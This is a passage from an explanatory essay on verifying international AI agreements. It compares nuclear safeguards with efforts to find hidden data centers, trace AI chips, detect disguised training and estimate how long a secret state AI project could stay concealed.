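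The replacement satellite, HotSat-2, went into orbit on 30 March 2026. Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure* shows its images of facilities in Cuba, India and Australia, including an oil refinery. The Federation of American Scientists left heat images of AI data centers to future research.

### Who uses the chips, and for what

Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity would not show who uses it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computers from cloud companies, and they often keep the arrangements secret. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user at Omaha, although DeepMind's parent company owns the building and the chips.

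An outsider also cannot see whether the chips are training a new model or running a finished one to answer users, which is called inference. An agreement might allow one and forbid the other. The traffic that would distinguish them passes between chips inside the building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a power meter that can detect training hidden in declared inference work, but someone has to install it at the data center.

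### How much Epoch AI has found

Epoch AI's public database covered 13 large American sites when it launched in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put their capacity at about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 15% of the total that chip makers had delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026 the database covered 96 sites with a total IT power of 15.1 GW. Epoch AI estimated that these sites held 46% of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

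The rise from 15% to 46% reflects more searching and wider coverage. It does not measure how likely a hidden site is to be found, because most sites in the database were never hidden. Epoch AI usually starts from a company announcement, a news report or someone else's list. The missing half is not necessarily secret either, since the database concentrates on the United States and on large sites that opened in 2024 or later. The average site in it has about 157 MW of IT power, so it provides little evidence about 10 MW sites.

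In a few cases, analysts found a site in overhead images after learning roughly where to look. They read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in New Albany, Ohio, while looking for one of Meta's. The Federation of American Scientists doubted that analysts could reliably find even the largest data centers in images without a location to start from, because the buildings may look too generic.

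### Where detection weakens

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares sites of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents to show how each signature fades as a site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten wrote it for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

| | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 10 MW | 1 MW | 0.1 MW |
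| Compared with the 54 kW centrifuge plant | 185 times | 19 times | 2 times |
| Usual cooling | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Air-cooled chillers | Ordinary air-conditioning units |
| Data centers above this power worldwide | 335–1,325 | About 1,325–30,000 | 10,000–30,000 |
| Other sites with steady demand | Bitcoin mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges | Millions of mid-size businesses in the United States alone |

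A 10 MW AI data center stands out because its cooling equipment is large for its building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a group of tall towers beside a 2,000-square-meter hall is unusual. A 1 MW data center would probably use air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels and offices also use. A 0.1 MW data center fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

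Not every AI data center has cooling towers. Abilene, one of the largest in the world, uses air-cooled chillers, which Epoch AI identified from a row of rectangular units with 24 fans each. A 10 MW site with the same kind of cooling would need far fewer of these units.

Electricity records have a similar problem. An AI data center draws power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But bitcoin mines and similar sites also have steady demand, and the United States has at least 137 of them, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each. The estimate of 335 to 1,325 large data centers dates from 2023 and probably misses many in China and many owned by private companies. At 1 MW the estimate is too wide for a searcher to know how many data centers to rule out. As in the earlier example of one plant among 10,000 buildings, even a test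 with a low rate of false alarms would flag mostly sites that are not AI data centers.

The 10 MW figure comes from an experiment by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who in 2025 published software that classifies satellite images of possible data centers. The software found every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The smallest was a university's computer cluster.

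Koopmanschap and Barten do not state how many sites above 10 MW were in the sample, so the software's perfect score on them is hard to judge. If there were ten, software that misses one site in four on average would still have found them all about 6% of the time. If there were 100, its chance of finding them all would be practically zero. The four misses are also a small sample, since software that finds half of such sites would miss all four about one time in 16. No site in the sample was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the software might begin to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten also give no false alarm rate, which a searcher would need before using the software on a whole country.

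They acknowledge that the number comes from a single analysis, which shows that software can find sites of that size but doesn't establish the smallest site that anyone could find. A greater effort might find smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that they do not publish. The result could also overstate how well software can find data centers with no visible fans, such as Amazon's.

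How much a missed site matters depends on what an agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that would limit a single training run to 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. According to Wasil and colleagues, the most powerful AI systems as of 2024 had taken about 10²⁵ operations to train. An H100-equivalent performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, which gives the following times to reach each limit.

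| Size of site | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 14 hours | 6 days | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 | 6 days | 2 months | 16 years |
| 100 | 2 months | 1.6 years | 160 years |

Real training takes longer because chips do not sustain their peak speed, but under the strictest proposal a 1 MW site that looks like a supermarket from above could still break the limit within weeks. Under the loosest, a violator who wanted to break the limit quickly would need a site well above 10,000 H100-equivalents, where satellites work best. The same detection methods could therefore be adequate for a loose agreement and nearly useless for a strict one.

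Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several smaller data centers of about 5,000 chips each could share one large training run as distributed training methods improve. This is one reason they prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings.

Smaller sites also employ fewer people who might talk about them, and they cost less. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, a 10 MW site costs about $380 million and a 0.1 MW site about $4 million.

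### Deliberate concealment

These results are for sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could conceal a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents. They think hiding 100,000 would be difficult but can't rule it out, and they say their estimates for concealed sites are very uncertain.

Wasil and colleagues mention that a state might evade these methods by building underground, disguising a data center as another large energy user, or dividing the chips among several sites. Utility records do not cover a site that generates its own power. Cooling and power use are separate signatures, so a state would have to hide both, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that checking both narrows the list of suspected sites more than checking either alone. Vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions might help confirm a suspected underground site, but the sensors have to be nearby,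 as they do for centrifuges.

The seabed is one proposed hiding place, because cold water would carry away the heat. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, judged the seabed a less likely site than underground or in an industrial building on land. They estimated that 100,000 H100s would draw about 150 MW, which undersea cables could easily supply.

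An underwater data center would be difficult to maintain. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Many common faults need somebody to replug or clean a part by hand. Teague and colleagues thought that satellites would probably not detect the heat of a working site except in shallow, calm water. But outsiders could notice the construction, because only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and they carry transponders that broadcast their positions.

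Data on chip production and ownership gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden data center. Of about 20.2 million AI chips produced, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as the approximate limit for the largest hidden site. At about 1 kW each, a million chips would draw 1 GW, as much as New Carlisle, so physical signatures would expose a hidden site long before it grew that large. The limit also assumes that owners put their chips where they say they do, but a government that wanted a secret site could take chips from a company whose purchases are well documented.

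## How far the nuclear lessons carry over to AI

Foreign intelligence located most of the hidden nuclear plants, and physical traces such as enriched dust then confirmed what they were. Large data centers are much easier to see than centrifuge halls, which suggests that states could use similar means to check an agreement limiting AI.

### Three premises and the objections to them

The claim about intelligence fits the known cases. Intelligence services supplied the leads on Libya, Natanz, al-Kibar and Fordow, and swipe samples later showed that Iran's declarations were incomplete. But nobody can count the plants that intelligence missed, and even one of the known plants, Kangson, had reportedly run for years before American officials knew of it.

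A secret AI project might also give spies fewer useful sources. A centrifuge program needs machinists, chemists and foreign suppliers for years before it produces anything. AI researchers can use computers in a building they have never visited, so a defector who knew what a project was doing might not know where the computers were. The electricians who worked in the building might not know what it was for. Whoever told the Iranian opposition about Natanz similarly mistook it for a fuel plant.

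AI could make human sources both more valuable and harder to run. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap but flood analysts with disinformation and noise, which would make human sources more important. It also points out that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate.

The biggest data centers are easy to see, but there is less evidence that those below about 10 MW are. Whether that matters depends on how much computing a violation takes and whether it must all be in one place.

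The conclusion is the weakest part, because "similar means" has to include some way of confirming a suspicion. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says that satellite images and intelligence operations can show roughly what another state is doing, such as its investments in computing and power. It considers these methods of limited use for checking rules about computing, because outsiders have no reliable way to learn what a state's computers are doing.

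### Computing leaves no dust

Nuclear work contaminates the site where it happens. At Kalaye Electric, inspectors found particles of enriched uranium even after Iran had substantially altered the premises. In North Korea, the americium in a few particles of plutonium indicated that plutonium had been separated in at least three different years. Reprocessing also releases krypton-85, which monitors can detect off-site.

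A data center that has finished a forbidden training run looks the same as one that never started it. The trained model is a file, so the operator can copy it elsewhere and delete the records. An inspector who arrived a month late would find chips, cables and cooling equipment, all of which have lawful uses. Finding the building is therefore much less informative than finding a centrifuge hall.

One remedy is to measure the computing while it happens. During training, many chips repeat the same step in unison, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes an algorithm that searches power meter readings for this cycle, even when the operator mixes training with declared inference work. Over a long run, the algorithm detected most disguised training within a day. The best disguise the researchers found still escaped detection about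 one time in seven after a day, but it needed 93% more computing to produce an equally good model.

That is a strong result for a known site, but it doesn't help with a hidden one, where nobody has installed a meter. If a meter were installed after the run, it would not record the run itself, only what came later.

Another remedy resembles the material accounts the IAEA checks at declared plants. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips have done. A verifier reruns a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the remaining chip-hours would be too few for a violation.

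The accounts would have to cover nearly all of the computing. In a year, 10,000 H100-equivalents provide 87.6 million chip-hours. A training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 1.4 million of them at peak speed, or 1.6% of the total. Real training is slower and uses a larger share, but an operator who could account for only 90% of the year's computing would not have ruled out the run. The rerunning also requires a data center that both governments trust not to leak their secrets or contain tampered hardware, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order."

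States could avoid much of the problem by limiting hardware instead of what people do with it. An undeclared enrichment hall breaks a state's safeguards agreement whether or not it ever makes bomb material, and an unregistered group of chips could be a breach in the same way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, takes this approach. It would halt the development of AI far more capable than people until someone can show that it is safe, and it would require states to register every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. An inspector who found an unregistered cluster would not need to know what it had computed to establish a breach.

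But 16 H100s draw at most about 24 kW, less than half the power of a centrifuge plant that makes enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year. The rule is easy to apply once inspectors have found the chips, but it covers sites too small to have the high power draw that made data centers look easier to find than centrifuge plants.

### Many small sites

Centrifuge plants can be split up too, but the operator then has to move uranium between sites, while AI training sites exchange only data. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a run that needs 100,000 H100s is divided among 20 data centers with 5,000 each. Each would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a government determined to cheat would pay 30% more to split the work this way. They expect the method to become practical because companies already do something similar. Google trained its Gemini models across several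 data centers, though with fast connections that a hidden network might lack.

Harack and colleagues design their proposals for the worst case, in which dispersed training loses almost no efficiency, so an agreement has to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

The draft treaty had a gap of this kind. It already banned training across linked sites, but a violator could have used many small groups of chips, each below the registration limit and connected over ordinary internet lines. If inspectors found one group, its owner could deny that it belonged to anything larger. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of such networks and a resulting change to the draft, which now also limits the memory attached to an unregistered group of chips to 1,280 gigabytes. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of training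 a leading model in secret and forces the violator to use five times as many sites.

MIRI concludes that splitting an AI project across a hidden network would take tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and that the network would be highly unlikely to stay secret. The number of sites is uncertain because it comes from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. But the reasoning is sound, because splitting up a project gives more people the chance to report it, even though it makes the project harder to see from above. If each of 20,000 sites had a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of exposure, about 20 would be exposed each year. Inspectors would still have to link those sites to one another, and MIRI expects the operator to disguise the network traffic to make that harder.

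### The threshold that keeps falling

Physics determines how much fissile material a bomb needs, so the IAEA can plan around the same figure year after year. Centrifuges have improved, but this took decades.

AI has no such constant. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have required about 1,000 two years later. The amount of computing chips do per watt also grew about 1.6-fold each year. Together, the two trends would cut the power needed for a 100 MW training project to less than 1 MW in three years. A violator who could not get newer chips would benefit only from the algorithms, but would still need only about 4 MW, which is below the size that satellite searches have reliably found.

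These rates come from a period when companies competed freely, and an agreement that restricted research might slow them. Scher and Thiergart warned that progress could also speed up if AI systems took over much of the research. Either way, an agreement would need to lower its limit regularly, or inspectors would be enforcing a meaningless one.

Because better algorithms help everyone, a small hidden project would remain behind large lawful ones that used the same algorithms. This reduces the problem if the danger lies in being ahead of everyone else. But if the danger lies in a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, a hidden project would gain it eventually, even if others had done so first.

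### Controlling the supply

The closest parallel between the two fields is in supply. A secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges and UF6, and a secret AI project needs chips. In both cases, inspectors could track these goods instead of searching for the building.

| | Uranium enrichment | AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| Essential goods | Centrifuges and UF6 | AI chips |
| Who can make them | Any state with the right materials and a good workshop | Fewer than 20 factories |
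| Narrowest point | Special metals, magnets and valves from a limited number of firms | One company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips |
| Lawful demand | Small for centrifuges, large for many of the parts | Very large |
| Stock outside any controls | Small in most countries | Millions of chips sold before any agreement |

New chips are easier to control than new centrifuges. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the step that joins them to their memory. Only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce that memory. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. Iran, by contrast, learned to make its own centrifuges, and the IAEA no longer knows how many the country has.

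Old chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the companies that hold them, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. These are estimates from public information, and governments with access to sales records could presumably do better.

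Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to stay untraced. If those chips perform like H100s, they could finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations, the loosest of the proposed limits, in about six days at peak speed. A tenth of them could do it in two months. A million chips split into sites of 10,000 would fill 100 sites, each about the size at which sites start to become hard to find by satellite. One government is unlikely to control all the untraced chips, since many probably sit in universities and small companies that nobody has asked about their chips. But the untraced share is large enough that a count based on public records could not rule out a serious violation.

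Knowing who owns the equipment also doesn't reveal where it is. American analysts learned from purchase records that North Korea was seeking centrifuges years before outsiders could identify a plant, and chip sales records can likewise show who bought chips without showing where they are. Chips are also easier to resell than centrifuges because many more people have ordinary reasons to buy them.

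Many chips have evaded American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing capacity. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. By comparison, A. Q. Khan's network, the best-known case of nuclear smuggling, had a handful of customers, and two intelligence services spent years mapping it.

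The comparison is somewhat unfair to an AI agreement, because China has not agreed to the American controls and has no reason to enforce them. Under an agreement that both governments wanted, Chinese inspectors and tax officials might look for the same chips. But if the Chinese government were the violator, it could use the smuggled chips already in the country, which no seller's records place there.

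### Why Scher and Thiergart would track chips

In an appendix, Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should track the chips rather than search for data centers, partly because a state that already had the chips could probably hide each small site.

Data centers are the wrong unit for inspections. More than 80% of the electricity data centers used in 2024 went to work other than AI. A rule covering every site above 5 MW would send inspectors to hundreds or thousands of buildings without AI chips, including some that run a government's classified networks. States would resist those visits, and inspectors who got in would only be looking for chips anyway.

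Their last reason is the narrow supply chain. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory, follow them to a registered site, and use cameras to check that they stay there. The IAEA was once able to keep a similar count in Iran's centrifuge workshops.

Later chips might report their own location. A chip would answer coded messages from servers around the world, and the servers would time the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 km of the server. The reply depends on a secret key stored in the chip, and if somebody extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a capable government. Older chips would need an added device or regular visits.

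They still want inspectors to monitor data center construction too. Koopmanschap and Barten say an agreement has to keep new chips from being diverted, find existing chips that nobody declared, and make sure registered chips aren't used for anything forbidden. If the controls on new chips work, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts. Of the three jobs, they expect the search to fail first as the computing needed for a violation falls. They don't conclude that researchers should concentrate on it, because progress there may be harder than on the other two.

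### Insiders and inspectors

Wasil and colleagues list ten ways to verify an AI agreement. Five need no permission from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Customs officials, for example, might notice that a region was importing far more AI chips than its declared data centers could use. Banks might have to report unusually large purchases, as they already report suspected money laundering. Three other methods are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, and the last two rely on features built into the chips.

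Wasil and colleagues suggest offering whistleblowers money, legal protection and anonymous channels. Their model is an American program that pays people who report securities fraud 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. Merrill Lynch agreed in 2016 to pay $415 million over the misuse of customers' funds, and in 2018 the three people who exposed it received $83 million. A government running a secret project would probably not pay a fine that could fund the reward, so other states would have to put up the money. The government could also stop its employees from reaching anyone outside, so Wasil and colleagues propose regular in-person interviews.

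*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats insiders as a main line of defense and satellite images as a less robust supplement. It describes six largely independent layers of checks for computing that uses thousands of chips for months. The table lists the paper's reservations about each layer.

| Layer | How it would work | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and older chips may need replacing |
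| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with what the operator declared | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and similar sensors | Readings show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Technical problems remain, and the analysis needs trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
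| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepts | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

The layers that rely on people can be used soonest because they need no new technology. Their effectiveness is also the hardest to measure, and testing it would require a secret project for them to detect. The technical layers could eventually provide firmer evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect violators to be able to get around them until research makes substantial progress.

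Harack and colleagues similarly judge that rules on data center computing are unverifiable today but would be verifiable after about five years of serious effort. States would have to install special equipment in data centers and build one data center that all parties had checked. These methods apply to declared sites, so a government could cheat by installing all the equipment there and doing the forbidden work elsewhere.

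MIRI's proposed treaty would let the United States and China inspect suspected sites and sites chosen at random. Inspectors who got into an unregistered cluster might find evidence linking it to others. The treaty goes further than the IAEA's right to complementary access, but inspectors would still depend on the country to let them in, which North Korea and Iran refused to do for the IAEA.

A staged procedure might make refusals rarer. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a joint secretariat that would receive narrowly defined reports of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for managed access if the figures did not match. A request based on the secretariat's own accounts would be harder to dismiss as an enemy's fabrication than one based on American satellite images. The states would also agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what its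 consequences would be. Without such an agreement, the IAEA's Board waited until September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council for the non-compliance it had found in June 2025.

Many suspicions will probably still come from shared intelligence, which can be false, as the forged Niger papers show. Tips about AI may be harder to check. A state that reports a hidden plant can expect swipe samples to confirm or refute the tip. At a hidden data center, inspectors could confirm that chips were present, but in a dispute over what the chips had done, they might have only the governments' conflicting claims to go on.

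### How long could a secret AI project last?

Estimates published in 2026 address this indirectly, through how much computing a state could hide and how long it would need to do something dangerous with it. The most detailed come from the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centers.

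The project estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This 80% confidence interval is quoted in the discussion of the project's post *Additional research for Plan A*. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and does it competently, and that the United States also carries out its side well. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, though a reply in the same discussion cautions that this is the amount before any later detection. According to the post, team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

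At the efficiency expected of Google's Omaha site in 2028, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would draw about 660 MW. Hiding them in 10 MW data centers would take 66 sites, and that many would be noticeable. The estimate concerns avoiding *unambiguous* evidence, so American intelligence might well have strong suspicions it could not prove, as it did about Fordow for some time.

The scenario itself gives a similar figure and describes how the two governments reach it. In Hamamoto's (2026) summary, *What Is AI 2040?*, owners and chip makers publicly declare large purchases and sales, and inspectors check them. About 1% of the computing cannot be traced to a final location. Satellite images help find half of that, and the governments offer cash and amnesty for the rest. By the end of the first year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%.

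That is optimistic, since 22% of the chips have no identified owner today. The improvement would have to come from mandatory declarations and opened sales records. One percent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, and if the average chip performs about as well as an H100, smugglers have already moved more than that to China alone.

Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, puts the hidden share at 1.5% in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He reports the project's calculation that a state starting from that share would need more than a decade to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, similarly argues in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that about 99% of AI computing sits in large data centers that states could declare, and that a secret project on smuggled chips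 could not keep pace with open projects.

The estimate of a decade depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given result kept falling to a third each year, as it has in the past, a project with 1.5% of the world's chips could do after about four years what all the world's chips could do at the start. The paper predicts a much slower pace, because a secret project would have little computing for its own research and the agreement would hold back algorithmic progress elsewhere. But the plan also makes nearly all AI research public, so the hidden project could use whatever the open ones discovered. The paper therefore proposes that lawful projects grow mainly by adding computing, which cannot leak the way algorithms can.

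A longer project also gives others more time to find it. Suppose, for illustration, that spies, informants and inspectors together have a 2% chance of exposing a secret project in any month. The total risk of exposure then depends heavily on the amount of hidden computing, because that affects how long the project takes.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁷ operations at peak speed | Chance of discovery before the run ends |
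|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 6 days | Less than 1% |
| 100,000 | 2 months | 4% |
| 10,000 | 19 months | 32% |

At the same 2% a month, the chance of discovery over ten years is 91%. In reality, the largest project would be the easiest to notice, and much of its risk of discovery would come while its operators were gathering the chips and building the sites. The chances in different months would not be independent either, since a project that has survived for five years may be well hidden, as Kangson apparently was.

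The AI Futures Project's estimate assumes the agreement starts early. If governments waited until AI systems were already speeding up research, a secret project would begin with better algorithms and need less time to become dangerous. In the discussion of its post, the AI Futures Project says this would make secret projects "much more worrying."
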